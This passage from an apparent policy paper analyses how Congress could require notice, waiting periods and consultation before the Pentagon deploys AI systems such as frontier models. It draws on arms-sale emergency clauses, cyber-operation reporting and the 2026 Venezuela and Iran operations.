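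Observers disagree about how much the Senate bills would restrain the Pentagon, given their waivers. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Responsible Statecraft that the exceptions in Slotkin's and Gillibrand's bills were very strict, because senior officials would have to give a credible explanation. He conceded that the department would always find a way around Congress if determined to. González thought the undefined word "appropriate" would probably make Slotkin's bill meaningless.

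González's objection applies to notice as well as to the ban. A department that considers its human supervision already "appropriate" doesn't need a waiver, so it never has to write to Congress. Even a requirement for very detailed notice does little if the official who would send it can so easily decide that the requirement doesn't apply.

### Notices in the 2027 defence bill

Slotkin said in June that her text would probably go into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft contains similar limits, although Liang traces most of its language to a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. It would put the Pentagon's weapons review into law, but Basumallik and colleagues observe that it does not directly address the existing waiver.

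If Congress made the review compulsory and allowed no exceptions, the deputy secretary probably could not waive it, and there would be little left to report under section 1061. An official in a hurry would then have to break the law, wait, or interpret "appropriate human judgment" generously. The last option is the most tempting, and it would produce no notice. It would be better to write an emergency waiver into the statute, with a short deadline.

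The Senate draft would at least improve the evidence available for notices given after deployment. Liang reports that it would require autonomous weapons to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. Officials could then base a later notice on these records instead of their memories.

The House committee's draft would probably leave the waiver and section 1061 unchanged, because it requires the Pentagon to update its own policy within a year. The new policy would have to include procedures for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping the use of force, and their names would be useful in a notice.

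The Senate Armed Services Committee sets a much shorter deadline elsewhere in its bill. According to the committee's summary, the secretary must report Russian "grey zone" activities, which are hostile acts short of open war, within seven days. The Pentagon has to learn of those activities from others, but it signs the waivers itself, so it already knows about them. The contents list of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) also has a section on notice of sensitive military operations and another repealing existing reporting requirements, though neither heading mentions AI.

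Any of this may change in the final text, which Congress was still negotiating on 28 November (Huber, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*, 2026). Both versions expire if Congress does not pass a bill before 3 January. The work would then start again under Democratic committee leaders, because the Democrats won both chambers in November's elections (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026).

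### The 48-hour rule for cyber operations

The closest working precedent is section 395 of title 10 of the US Code, which requires the secretary of defence to notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 48 hours after a sensitive military cyber operation. The term covers offensive and defensive operations against a foreign country or terrorist organisation if they carry a significant risk of, for example, side effects, retaliation or unwanted detection. The section excludes covert actions because they have their own reporting rules.

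Congress evidently thought two days was enough for officials to write up an operation that may be as secret and complicated as most AI deployments. It is hard to see why notice of a weapons waiver should take 30 days. By the time the deputy secretary approves a waiver, someone has already had to describe the weapon and explain the urgency, and the notice needs little more. S. 4656 generally requires advance notice, but it also allows 48 hours in emergencies.

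The department's compliance is much harder to assess. Outsiders cannot match notices to operations, because both are normally secret. Committee members are only slightly better placed, since they would have to know about an operation to realise that its notice was missing. Leaks provide a crude check, because the secretary must ensure, as far as practicable, that the committees are told immediately when an operation becomes public without authorisation. Section 395 is therefore decent evidence that Congress can write a 48-hour duty for fast and secret operations, but it does little to show that officials obey it.

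The section would work imperfectly for AI deployments. It applies whether people or a model carry out the operation, which is an advantage, but the committees might not learn that a model was involved. Its 48-hour deadline also suits operations with a clear end. If a model defends a network for months, officials could argue that the 48 hours have not yet started. A rule for AI deployments should measure the deadline from when the system begins to act.

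### What legislators can still influence

The main argument for notice after the fact is that it doesn't delay a deployment when speed matters most. Kraus quotes the Pentagon's AI strategy as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Officials who believe this will resist any procedure that could delay a deployment, and they have a point when an attack is under way. But that objection hardly applies to a notice they write two days later.

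Requiring officials to give notice and explain their reasons within days also creates a record while the outcome is still uncertain, so they cannot choose the reasons that look best in hindsight. Some officials may act more carefully because they expect to sign such a statement, though this is unproven, and the effect would be weaker if nobody read the statement.

Notice also helps legislators know what to ask about. The 2026 defence act ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee on the future of AI by 1 April but did not require it to report that it had done so. According to Basumallik and colleagues, no public document showed at the end of June whether the committee existed. Senator Jim Banks had written to Hegseth in March to request a briefing. He knew what to ask for because Congress itself had required the committee, whereas legislators cannot request a briefing on a deployment they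 don't know about.

Whether legislators follow up on a notice depends on who runs the committees. Greenberg Traurig reports that Adam Smith, the Democrat in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has made oversight of the department his party's top priority on the committee and wants to bring back an investigations subcommittee. Legislators may read a notice that arrives in January 2027 more closely than they would have read the same notice a year earlier.

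The objection to notice after deployment is that it comes too late to influence the decision. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict accepts that national security bills often include waivers, but he told Responsible Statecraft that for weapons that could kill civilians with little human involvement, he would rather require a vote than rely on an official's finding and a report. If an autonomous weapon destroys the wrong building in its first hour, a notice on the fifth day can only help Congress prevent later mistakes.

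The power grid case shows where this objection holds. Section 1061 probably would not apply, since the directive behind it covers only weapons. Section 395 might apply if the model disabled the attacker's computers abroad, but it would not cover work confined to American utilities. But suppose Congress applied each deadline to this kind of deployment, counting from hour 36.

| Deadline | Latest notice | What has happened by then |
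|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | Hour 84, midway through the fourth day | The attack is still going on |
| 5 days | Between days 6 and 7 | The attack is still going on |
| 30 days | Between days 31 and 32 | The attack ended three weeks ago, and the system is still running |

None of these deadlines would delay the deployment. Under either of the shorter ones, the committees would have at least three days before the attack ended to ask who will switch the system off and when. Under the 30-day rule, they would first hear of the deployment three weeks after the original justification for it had ended, but they would still have about a week to influence it before the developer replaced the model on day 40.

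The notice would be most useful here if it stated how long the deployment should last. If the secretary wrote "until the attack ends", members could cite that to him on day 10. Because of the gap that Basumallik and colleagues found in section 1061, the department could keep the model running past the stated period without telling anyone. Requiring a new notice for each extension would close the gap. If the replacement model differed substantially, Slotkin's rule on modifications would require another notice within five days of the switch.

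Notice after deployment suits AI systems that keep running better than it suits single strikes, because legislators can still affect the many later decisions a continuing deployment involves. But it gives them no new power over those decisions, and an administration that wants to keep the system can acknowledge their objections and continue. Notice also comes too late to affect the first two days. For example, if the model cut off electricity to a hospital at hour 40, the committees would read about it at hour 84.

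## Advance notice, waiting periods and emergency exceptions

Legislators can change a deployment if they are notified before it happens and have time to react. A waiting period guarantees that time. Legislators can use it to object, bargain or legislate, but the deployment goes ahead if they stay silent.

### What legislators do with the time

Congress has used advance notice and waiting periods to review large arms sales since the 1970s. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026), section 36 of the Arms Export Control Act requires the president to notify Congress 30 calendar days before completing a large sale to a foreign country. For NATO members and five other close partners, including Israel and Japan, the period is 15 days. The period continues to run during a congressional recess. Congress can block a sale by passing a joint resolution of disapproval, but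 the president can veto it, and no such resolution has ever blocked a sale.

The act at least gives opponents a fast track in the Senate. If the Foreign Relations Committee does not report a resolution within ten days, a senator who supports it can move to bring it to the floor, where debate is limited to ten hours. For government-to-government sales to the close partners, senators can do this after five days. House members have no equivalent way to bypass their committee. Without a fast track, legislators can rarely pass a contested measure in two weeks.

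Legislators have achieved more by bargaining than by legislating. In 1981 the House voted against President Reagan's plan to sell radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia. The Senate let the sale proceed after Reagan made written commitments, and Congress later required him to certify, before the aircraft were delivered, that he had met them. Reagan had good reason to negotiate because Congress still had a legislative veto over arms sales, which allowed the two chambers to cancel a sale without sending a bill to the president.

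Five years later Congress had to use an ordinary resolution to oppose a sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia. Both chambers passed it by large majorities. Reagan vetoed it, but on the same day he dropped the weapon opponents disliked most, the Stinger anti-aircraft missile, from the package. The Senate then fell one vote short of overriding the veto.

Much of the bargaining over arms sales now happens before the formal notice that starts the review period. By custom, the State Department tells the two foreign affairs committees about a sale 20 to 40 days before that notice. If a member places a "hold" on the sale, the department generally doesn't send the notice until the member is satisfied. In September 2026 the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee announced a hold on $2.8 billion of heavy weapons for Israel, according to ABC News' *Top Democrat places hold on Trump administration's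 plan to sell heavy bombs* (2026). No statute requires the department to respect a hold, and the Stimson Center's *Eroding What's Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight* counts two occasions early in Trump's current term when he ignored holds.

Advance notice of an AI deployment would probably work much the same way. A committee that disliked the plan would be unlikely to get a law passed in time, but it could ask for a narrower set of networks, a human check on the riskiest commands or a date for switching the system off. A department that needs the committee's support for its budget might agree.

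### Section 3(d) of S. 4656

Gillibrand's bill in the U.S. Senate, S. 4656, applies a short waiting period to military AI. The first paragraph of section 3(d) requires 15 days' notice to the armed services committees before the first deployment in each high-consequence category. It does not require notice to the defence appropriators, who control the money and receive most other military notices.

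Under the second paragraph, besides the mission, testing, safeguards and accountable people, the notice must describe the application, its operating environment, the fallback procedures and, where appropriate, the targets or decisions it will deal with. The secretary can add anything else he thinks appropriate.

Officials should already have nearly all of this information, because section 3(c) requires them to test the application, document its intended missions and known failures, and write shutdown procedures before a senior official approves it. The notice need not summarise the legal review or say how long the deployment will last, though both would be useful.

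The third paragraph contains the 48-hour exception for "extraordinary circumstances". A late notice must still include all the required contents. The accompanying statement must describe the circumstances "necessitating delayed notice", which is more demanding than "extraordinary circumstances" alone. A committee could fairly ask why the secretary could not write beforehand, and a general description of world threats would not explain the delay.

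The rest of the mechanism has gaps. Section 3 has no fast track for a resolution of disapproval and no stated consequence if the secretary sends no notice. It sets a minimum rank for the official who approves the application but does not expressly stop the secretary from delegating the finding of extraordinary circumstances. The exception also cancels the waiting period instead of postponing it, so once the secretary has sent a late notice, the department can keep the system running indefinitely.

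### The dates in the power grid case

The department deployed its model at hour 36. Ordinary notice is due fifteen days before deployment, so it would have been due thirteen and a half days before hour 0, when someone first detected the attack.

Even if the department had sent the notice at hour 0, when it saw the intruders, it would have had to wait until day 15 to switch the model on, five days after the attack ended. Under the exception, the notice is due by hour 84. A department without an earlier notice to rely on would need the exception for any attack that moves faster than 15 days. That presumably includes most attacks that would make officials want a frontier model quickly, so most urgent deployments would in practice rely on the exception.

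Congress could instead let the department use the model first and start the waiting period later. If the notice arrived at hour 84 and the 15 days began then, the department would have the model throughout the attack, and the period would end at hour 444, midway through the nineteenth day. The committees would have 15 days to object to the department keeping the model, and more than half of that time would come after the attack had ended.

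### The emergency clause for arms sales

The arms export law has a very similar exception with a much longer record. The president can skip the review period by stating in the formal notice that "an emergency exists" which requires the sale immediately "in the national security interests of the United States". The act does not define "emergency", but the president must include a detailed justification that describes the emergency and the interests involved.

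This clause is stricter than S. 4656 in one respect. It waives only the waiting period, so the government still notifies Congress before completing the sale. Gillibrand's exception would also waive advance notice.

The best-documented use came on 24 May 2019, when the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, notified Congress of 22 arms transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, worth about $8.1 billion. He cited the threat from Iran, including attacks on Saudi and Emirati targets by Yemen's Houthi movement with Iranian-designed drones and missiles. The State Department Office of Inspector General (2020) reviewed the decision at the request of members of Congress. It found that members already had holds on 15 of the 22 transfers, six of them for more than a year. Their main concern was the number of civilians the Saudi-led coalition was killing in airstrikes on Yemen.

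The State Department blacked out parts of the timeline and most of the delivery figures in the public version of the inspector general's report. Engel (2020), who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sent its members an unredacted copy. The full version shows that staff first proposed using the emergency clause on 3 April, when Pompeo asked for ways to proceed with the sales. On 4 May he told them to complete the certification by 24 May, and he signed it on 23 May.

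Fifty days passed between the proposal and the signature. If the department had sent ordinary notices on 3 April, the 30-day period would have ended on 3 May, the day before Pompeo set his deadline. Officials told the inspector general that the final decision coincided with increased Iranian threats, which may well be true, but by then the department had been preparing for an emergency for weeks.

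Deliveries were slow. Inspectors working between late October and mid-December 2019, five to seven months after the certification, found that buyers had taken full delivery of only four of the 22 transfers. Officials expected deliveries on 11 to begin by the end of the year and said that five would not begin until 2020 or later. Of the $3.9 billion in government-to-government sales, buyers had accepted and funded $20 million, or about half of one per cent, and one government had rejected its offer. The department moved faster on sales by private companies, issuing all 13 export licences by June. Precision-guided bombs, which members of Congress had objected to most, were among the first items to arrive.

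The inspector general concluded that Pompeo had followed the act's requirements. The office did not assess whether an emergency existed, because the act does not define the word and gives the executive wide discretion. It also found that the department had not fully assessed the risk to civilians from the guided bombs. Pompeo had therefore removed outside review from sales that the department had not finished reviewing itself.

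Congress objected too late to stop the sales. In June the Senate passed resolutions against all 22 transfers. The House passed three of them in July, but Trump vetoed those three and the Senate failed to override him. The sales would probably have gone ahead under the ordinary procedure too, so the emergency clause mainly spared the administration a delay of about a month and an argument before it began issuing licences.

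### Ten uses in seven years

The inspector general listed only three earlier uses of the clause, by Presidents Carter in 1979, Reagan in 1984 and George H. W. Bush in 1990. When the Biden administration used it for Israel in December 2023, PBS News' *The Biden administration once again bypasses Congress on an emergency weapons sale* (2023) described such decisions as rare. Administrations used the clause ten times between May 2019 and May 2026, counting each date on which they notified Congress as one use.

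| Date of notice | Buyers | What the sale covered |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May 2019 | Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates, Jordan | 22 transfers, about $8.1 billion |
| 24 April 2022 | Ukraine | Ammunition |
| 8 and 29 December 2023 | Israel | Tank shells, then artillery shells |
| 29 April and 10 May 2024 | Ukraine | Support for air defence missiles, then three rocket launchers |
| 28 February 2025 | Israel | Bombs, guidance kits and bulldozers |
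| 6 March 2026 | Israel | Bombs, nearly $660 million |
| 19 March 2026 | United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Jordan | Radars, missiles and aircraft support, at least $16.5 billion |
| 1 May 2026 | Bahrain, Israel, Kuwait, Qatar, United Arab Emirates | Patriot missiles, guided rockets and a command system, about $25.8 billion |

The three uses in 2026 came after the United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February. The table takes its figure for the March sales to the Gulf from Responsible Statecraft's *Emergency waivers move arms for Israel, UAE to speed lane*. Mediaite's *Trump Admin Uses Wartime Powers to Sidestep Congress* gives a different estimate, above $23 billion, and reports that the administration had never formally submitted some of the deals to Congress.

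The Congressional Record (2026) prints the 1 May notices in full. Secretary of State Marco Rubio justified them by citing hundreds of Iranian missile and drone strikes on the five buyers. A ceasefire was by then more than three weeks old, according to Reuters' *US bypasses congressional review for military sales of $8.6 billion* (2026). Reuters' $8.6 billion figure covers five new sales. The notices also add $17.2 billion to three older sales of Patriot missiles, bringing the total to about $25.8 billion.

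Rubio's finding extends to "any further amendments specific to the cost, quantity, or requirements of these cases". Read literally, this wording could allow one emergency in May 2026 to excuse additions that nobody had yet proposed. The equivalent for AI would be a finding that covered every later version of a model.

### How many of the emergencies had a real deadline

Skipping a 30-day wait helps only if something useful can happen in those 30 days. Of the 22 orders in 2019, buyers had received four in full after five to seven months, so at most those four (18 per cent) can have arrived in full during the period that Pompeo waived. More buyers may have received partial deliveries in that time, but the inspector general's figures don't show how many.

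The March 2026 sales look similar. Responsible Statecraft found that nearly all of the State Department's announcements indicated that companies still had to make the weapons, although some of Israel's bombs would come from existing stocks. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that only one of the items for the three Arab buyers was available for export. Elias Yousif of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, concluded that the purpose was to avoid scrutiny.

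The ammunition sales are the most likely exceptions, because Ukraine and Israel were fighting when they bought the ammunition. Even then, the time saved could be small. The Stimson Center's *Emergency Declaration for Arms Transfers to Israel* notes that Israel's ordinary review lasts only 15 days. There seems to be no audit of the later sales like the one for 2019, so the exact share can't be calculated. It is probably a small minority by value, but it could be a good deal higher by number of occasions.

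The administration has a partial answer. A buyer that signs a month earlier may get an earlier place in the factory's queue, and Rubio argues in his memorandum that the sales would also deter further attacks. Both points have some merit, but they would apply to almost any sale to a threatened country. If they are enough to justify waiving the waiting period, it serves no purpose in the cases where members are most likely to care about it.

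In Common Dreams' *US Argues 'Emergency' of Iran War Means Israel Needs 20,000+ More Bombs* (2026), Meeks makes a different complaint about the bombs for Israel. He calls the emergency one "of the Trump administration's own creation", since the administration had insisted it was fully prepared for the war. The same problem could arise with AI. If a department has planned a cyber operation for Friday, it knows on Monday that it will want the model, so its own timetable shouldn't count as an extraordinary circumstance.

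Arms sales are an imperfect guide because software is delivered immediately. The model in the power grid case starts running at hour 36, so the deployment would easily pass a test based on delivery dates. It is harder to justify on day 10, when the emergency has ended but the system is still running. More worrying, Pompeo used the emergency clause mostly for sales that members of Congress had already objected to. A secretary whose AI plan had met opposition in committee might likewise be tempted to keep it ready for the next crisis.

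### Keeping an exception narrow

Congress may soon have a chance to tighten such clauses. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, urges it to use its present opportunity to start limiting presidents' emergency powers in general. An exception for AI deployments could include several kinds of limit, and the arms sales give some idea of how well each would work.

The easiest safeguard to adopt is a signature that the secretary cannot delegate. It would prevent the official in the greatest hurry, such as a member of the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board, from invoking the exception. The arms clause names the president, but an executive order delegated the power to the secretary of state. Requiring Trump's own signature probably would not have stopped the 2019 sales, since he vetoed the resolutions against them. A required signature makes clear who is responsible for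 a decision, but it can do little to prevent one that the whole leadership wants.

Written reasons have a similar weakness if they need only describe a threat. Rubio's memorandum of May 2026 covers eight notices and gives no delivery date for any of them. It would help to require answers to specific questions:

- When did officials first consider this deployment?
- What would go wrong if they waited 15 days?
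- Has any committee objected to it?

In 2019, the first answer would have been 3 April, and the second would have been difficult to give for weapons the buyers had not yet agreed to buy.

Limiting the emergency exception to the urgent part of the deployment would probably have made the largest difference. Pompeo's list included a $71 million "transformation project" for the Saudi defence ministry, maintenance for fighter engines and training for the Emirati presidential guard. If he had needed a separate finding for each transfer, he could hardly have claimed that all of them had to start within a month. In the power grid case, the finding would cover the attack in progress, the networks under threat and the version of the model that officials had chosen. Officials may not know at hour 36 which networks will be in danger at hour 50, so the law should let them extend the finding by sending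 another short notice.

The arms law's existing rule for upgrades could apply to the new model on day 40. If equipment becomes more capable before delivery than the original notice described, the president must report the change at least 45 days before delivering the equipment, and a large enough upgrade counts as a new sale. Forty-five days would be far too long for software that changes every two months, but the principle that permission for one capability does not cover a greater one applies at least as well to AI models as to missiles.

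Automatic expiry suits AI better than arms, because a government can switch off its own software more easily than it can recall bombs from a foreign air force. Without any expiry, a finding made at hour 36 would still justify using the system a year later. The emergency permission could lapse after 30 days unless the department had by then sent a full notice and waited 15 days, as the ordinary rule requires. This would give the department a reason to send the notice promptly. A confirmation vote would be stricter.

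Officials should send a brief notice when they deploy the system and a full one within two weeks, with test results and the system's record so far. S. 4656 would require the complete contents within 48 hours. In the power grid case, officials would be summarising their tests at hour 84, with the attack still under way, and would probably write something short and vague. Splitting the notice would give the committees better information and distract fewer people during an attack.

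If Congress could have only two of these limits, the restriction to the urgent part and the automatic expiry look like the best choice, because they bind even a secretary whose reasons are weak. The signature and the written reasons work only if someone would be embarrassed by a weak justification, and the experience of 2019 gives little reason to expect that.

A tight exception may also push officials to avoid the notice rule in other ways. The inspector general found that between January 2017 and late 2019 the State Department approved 4,221 transfers to Saudi Arabia and the Emirates that were below the thresholds for notice. Approving them without notice was legal. Together they were worth $11.2 billion, more than the emergency sales, and some contained parts for the kinds of guided bombs that members had put on hold. An AI department that wanted to avoid a strict emergency clause could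 likewise split a deployment into pieces, or describe it as something that needs no notice.

### The argument that nobody can list emergencies in advance

The executive usually replies that real emergencies are unpredictable. If Congress writes a list of emergencies, the next crisis will not be on it, and officials will either break the law or hesitate while the damage spreads. Leaving "emergency" undefined, as the arms law does, avoids that risk.

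This is a good argument against narrow definitions, but the limits above don't require them. They let the secretary decide whether an emergency exists and restrict what follows from his decision. After an unforeseen kind of attack, the department could still act at hour 36, but it could not keep the system running for a year or add three unrelated projects.

Officials could also say that the ordinary procedure can take longer than the formal waiting period. Department staff told the inspector general that congressional review was holding up exports, and six of the transfers in 2019 had been on hold for over a year. An official who expects a 15-day wait to become open-ended has a strong incentive to declare an emergency. If Congress wants emergency declarations to stay rare, it should probably give up the informal hold and let the waiting period for AI deployments end after 15 days. Members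 would lose some of their leverage over ordinary deployments, which many of them would dislike.

Officials can also prepare for some emergencies, such as an attack on the power grid, without knowing when they will happen. The department could send a notice explaining how it would use a frontier model to defend the grid, early enough that the 15-day notice period ends long before any attack. S. 4656 would allow this because it requires notice for a category of application, not for each system. At hour 36, the department would then have to send the committees, at most, a short message naming the model and the networks.

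Such a standing notice could not include test results for a model that no company had yet built, and a vague one would in effect permit almost anything. The committees would have to insist on details that don't depend on the model, such as which commands need human approval and who can order a shutdown. They would have 15 days to do so while no attack was under way.

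## Consultation before the decision, and briefing only a few members

A department that can't wait 15 days during an attack can nearly always telephone legislators, and a duty to consult requires it to ask for their views when it calls.

### When a call counts as consultation

A government consults legislators only if it contacts them while the decision can still change. In October 1983 President Reagan signed the order to invade Grenada at about six in the evening, then met congressional leaders at about eight. American troops landed the next morning. Because Reagan had already made the decision when he met the leaders, he was notifying them rather than consulting them.

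The House committee that worked on the War Powers Resolution in 1973 used a similar test. It wrote that consultation meant asking members for advice while "a decision is pending", and that merely informing them was not enough.

The test is imprecise because a president can cancel an operation until it starts. But people who have just signed an order seldom look for reasons to withdraw it. For an AI deployment, the easiest version to check would compare the time of the call to legislators with the time on the official's written approval.

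### Section 3 of the War Powers Resolution

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto to recover some influence over decisions to go to war. Section 3, codified as *Consultation; initial and regular consultations*, requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending American forces into hostilities or into a situation where fighting is clearly imminent. The president must then keep consulting regularly until the forces have left.

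The duty to consult in section 3 of the War Powers Resolution is hard to enforce because the section doesn't specify which members the president must speak to, how early, or what he must tell them. It also leaves him to judge when consultation is possible, and sets no penalty if he judges wrongly. The resolution is much more exact about written reports, which are due within 48 hours. The Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* counts 127 reports between 1975 and 2009, only one of which cited the provision that starts the resolution's 60-day limit on fighting without approval. Nobody can make a similar count of consultations, because section 3 doesn't require anyone to record them.

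Section 3 covers armed forces entering hostilities, so it would not apply to most AI deployments, such as using a model to shut intruders out of a power company's network. But the record under section 3 shows how administrations treat a duty to consult when they interpret that duty themselves. Two operations from 2026 are especially relevant because the military reportedly used a frontier model in both.

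### Venezuela, January 2026

On 3 January 2026, American forces attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Secretary of State Marco Rubio confirmed that the administration had not told Congress beforehand, the fact-checking site PolitiFact reported (Jacobson, 2026). Even the Gang of Eight had no warning. This group consists of the Democratic and Republican leaders of each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee.

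Rubio told reporters that the Venezuela operation had been a "trigger-based mission" (The Washington Times, 2026). He said officials had watched the conditions for several nights, and he could not call members to tell them that something might happen "in the next 15 days". Trump's reason was that "Congress has a tendency to leak" (OPB, *Top Republicans praise Venezuela operation as some lawmakers question legal authority*, 2026). Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, argued in Deseret News that merely assembling the Gang of Eight during the December holiday would have set off alerts.

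Rubio's point explains why officials couldn't give members a date, but not why they couldn't ask members in December whether the operation was a good idea. A shortage of time can't have been the real obstacle, because Trump had indicated weeks in advance that he wouldn't brief lawmakers before any land operation, according to The Pulse of NH's *Republicans largely back Trump on Venezuela action, Democrats decry it as unjustified*.

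The fear of leaks is a more serious reason, because a leak could have got the raiding party killed. If "possible" in section 3 means "safely possible", Trump has an argument. But surprise mattered just as much in 2011, when President Obama briefed the Gang of Eight before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, according to The National (2026). The complaints were also not purely partisan, since Senator Susan Collins, a Republican, wrote that Congress should have been told earlier, as The Daily Signal reports.

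Democrats complained about the earlier briefings as well as the missing call. Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that Rubio had "repeatedly denied to Congress" any intention to force regime change. Other Democrats made the same charge in Arab News' *Democratic US lawmakers say they were misled on Venezuela, demand a plan* (2026). If they are right, those briefings were worse than no briefing, because members who believed them had less reason to object.

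Two days after the raid, the administration held a classified briefing for what The Washington Times called something closer to a "Gang of 16", adding the leaders of the armed services and foreign affairs committees to the usual group. The main secret was already out, but the meeting showed that officials could gather twice the usual number of members in one evening.

### Iran, February 2026

Eight weeks later, the administration did more to inform legislators. On Tuesday 24 February, Rubio briefed the Gang of Eight on Iran for an hour. He telephoned them again on Friday night, shortly before the United States and Israel attacked, and reached seven of them. An official cited by Michigan Public (2026) said the administration notified the armed services committees early on Saturday, after the strikes had begun.

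Friday's calls were plainly notice, and the White House press secretary used that word, according to Mediaite's *WH Says ‘Gang of Eight’ Was Notified Ahead of US-Israeli Strikes*.

Tuesday's briefing is harder to classify. NOTUS's *Gang of Eight Tries to Gauge How Close Trump Is* reports that diplomats were still talking to Iran and that members came out trying to gauge what part Congress would have, if any. The decision may still have been open. But Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet summarising a New York Times report, states that Rubio did not mention that the administration was considering an operation against Iran's leadership as well as its nuclear and missile programmes. Members can't give useful advice on a plan if officials conceal its main aim, so the test needs a second condition, that members know what officials are actually deciding.

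Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was one of the seven Rubio reached. Trump justified the attack by citing "imminent threats", but Warner said that weekend that he had seen no intelligence that Iran was about to strike first (Sen. Warner's office, 2026). Warner might have been wrong, but a president would still want to hear the doubts of someone like him on the Tuesday, before giving the order.

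Administrations can also consult only members of their own party, which leaves out most of the legislators likely to object. Before the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, officials told Republicans but not Democrats, according to Jacobson. The National reports that the Gang of Eight received no notice, which may describe the same events.

### What members heard about AI

Two people with knowledge of the Venezuela operation told Axios that the military used Claude during the raid, not only in planning it (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026). Axios could not confirm what Claude did. The military had previously used it to analyse satellite images and intelligence.

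The evidence for Iran is better. The use of AI to choose targets there is well established, though Claude's specific part in it is less so. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets and weapons. The program had included Claude since late 2024. DefenseScoop reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, confirmed that his forces used "advanced AI tools", without naming them, and said that humans would always make the final decisions. The claim that Claude was among the tools used in the first attack comes from a single unnamed source in Free Malaysia Today's *US uses Anthropic AI, B-2 bombers and suicide drones in Iran strikes* (2026).

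Press accounts of the briefings to Congress mention timing, intelligence and war aims, but not AI. Somebody may have raised it in private. On 12 March, however, more than 100 House Democrats, led by Jacobs, Ansari and Crow (2026), wrote to Hegseth with basic questions, such as what part AI played in selecting targets and at what point a person reviewed its work. They also asked whether Maven had identified the girls' school in Minab as a target. An American missile had killed more than 170 people there on the first day of the war.

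Himes, one of the eight members entitled to the most sensitive briefings, signed the letter, so two weeks into the war he was asking in public whether the military used AI to pick targets. He may have known some of the answers and wanted them on the record, but the letter suggests that nobody had volunteered much. In a July letter, Sen. Schiff's office (2026) was still demanding the complete investigation of the strike.

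AI may have played no part in the strike on the school. According to Klare, the most likely cause is that someone failed to update old intelligence maps, which still showed a military base. Even so, knowing about the AI could have led members to ask whether the intelligence was current. Defense One (2026) explains that intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools, and that AI can do days or hours of planning work in seconds. A member who heard this on 24 February could have asked when anyone had last checked the lists against recent images. That question requires no knowledge of machine learning, but members are more likely to think of it if they know how fast the later steps will go.

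### The covert-action statute, step by step

A covert action is an attempt by the government to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding its own role. The Venezuela raid was secret but not covert, since Trump announced it the same morning. Congress regulates covert actions through section 3093 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, which is much more exact than section 3.

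1. The president makes a written "finding" that the action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. If there is no time to write one, someone must record his decision as he makes it and turn the record into a written finding within 48 hours. The finding must name the agencies taking part and cannot authorise a breach of the Constitution or any statute.
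2. He reports the finding in writing to the two intelligence committees as soon as possible after approving it and before the action starts.
3. If he decides that "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" make it essential to limit access, he may report to the Gang of Eight alone, plus any other congressional leaders he chooses. He must give them written reasons. He must also tell the other committee members that a restricted finding exists and describe it in general terms.
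4. Within 180 days he must either open the finding to all the committee members or give the smaller group fresh written reasons for keeping it closed. He can renew the restriction indefinitely.
5. If he gives no notice beforehand, he must fully inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.
6. He must report any significant change to the action in the same way.

The law does not define "timely", so step 5 leaves the largest gap. In a 1986 opinion, the Justice Department interpreted an earlier version of the wording as giving the president very wide latitude.

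Strictly speaking, the covert action law is a notice law, because the president reports a finding he has already approved. But members get a specific document, normally before the action begins, and the president must record who received it and when. The next section of the code forbids spending on a covert action without a finding, so an official who proceeds without one also misuses public money. Section 3 of the War Powers Resolution has no equivalent provisions.

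The statute would seldom apply to an AI deployment. It excludes traditional military activities, and it would not cover the power grid case because that takes place inside the United States. It would apply if the Central Intelligence Agency used a frontier model to run a secret influence campaign abroad, but the report might not mention the model, as is also true under the 48-hour rule for cyber operations. The finding must disclose outside parties who take a significant part, but it need not disclose government contractors, and an AI supplier would usually be one.

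Parts of it would still work well in a law on AI. Step 4 requires officials to justify secrecy again after the crisis has passed, and Step 6 would probably cover replacing one model with a much more capable one.

### Eight members without their staff

One argument for briefing only a few members is that it is faster, since an official can telephone eight people in an evening but cannot easily convene two committees. Another is that a president who fears leaks may otherwise tell nobody, as in January 2026, so briefing a very small group may be the realistic alternative.

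The argument against briefing only a few members is that they cannot check what they are told. The statute does not mention staff, but administrations have usually kept them out of Gang of Eight briefings, and the members who attend cannot discuss the matter with colleagues afterwards. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney after a briefing on a secret surveillance programme. He said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and that without staff or counsel he could not evaluate the programme, much less endorse it. He put a copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure rooms so that he could later prove he had raised concerns. The programme continued. The secrecy rules kept Rockefeller from telling anyone else about his concerns, and the administration could truthfully claim that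 it had briefed congressional leaders.

Rockefeller's problem would be worse with AI. A senator with twenty years on military committees can judge a helicopter raid fairly well without help, because he or she knows what tends to go wrong and how foreign governments react. Very few members could tell whether a 98 per cent score on a simulated network predicts performance on a real one, or would think to ask whether the engineers had tested the version they were about to install. A specialist might spot either problem in minutes. The officials giving the briefing will have their own specialists, so a member without any will be the only person there who can't judge the answers.

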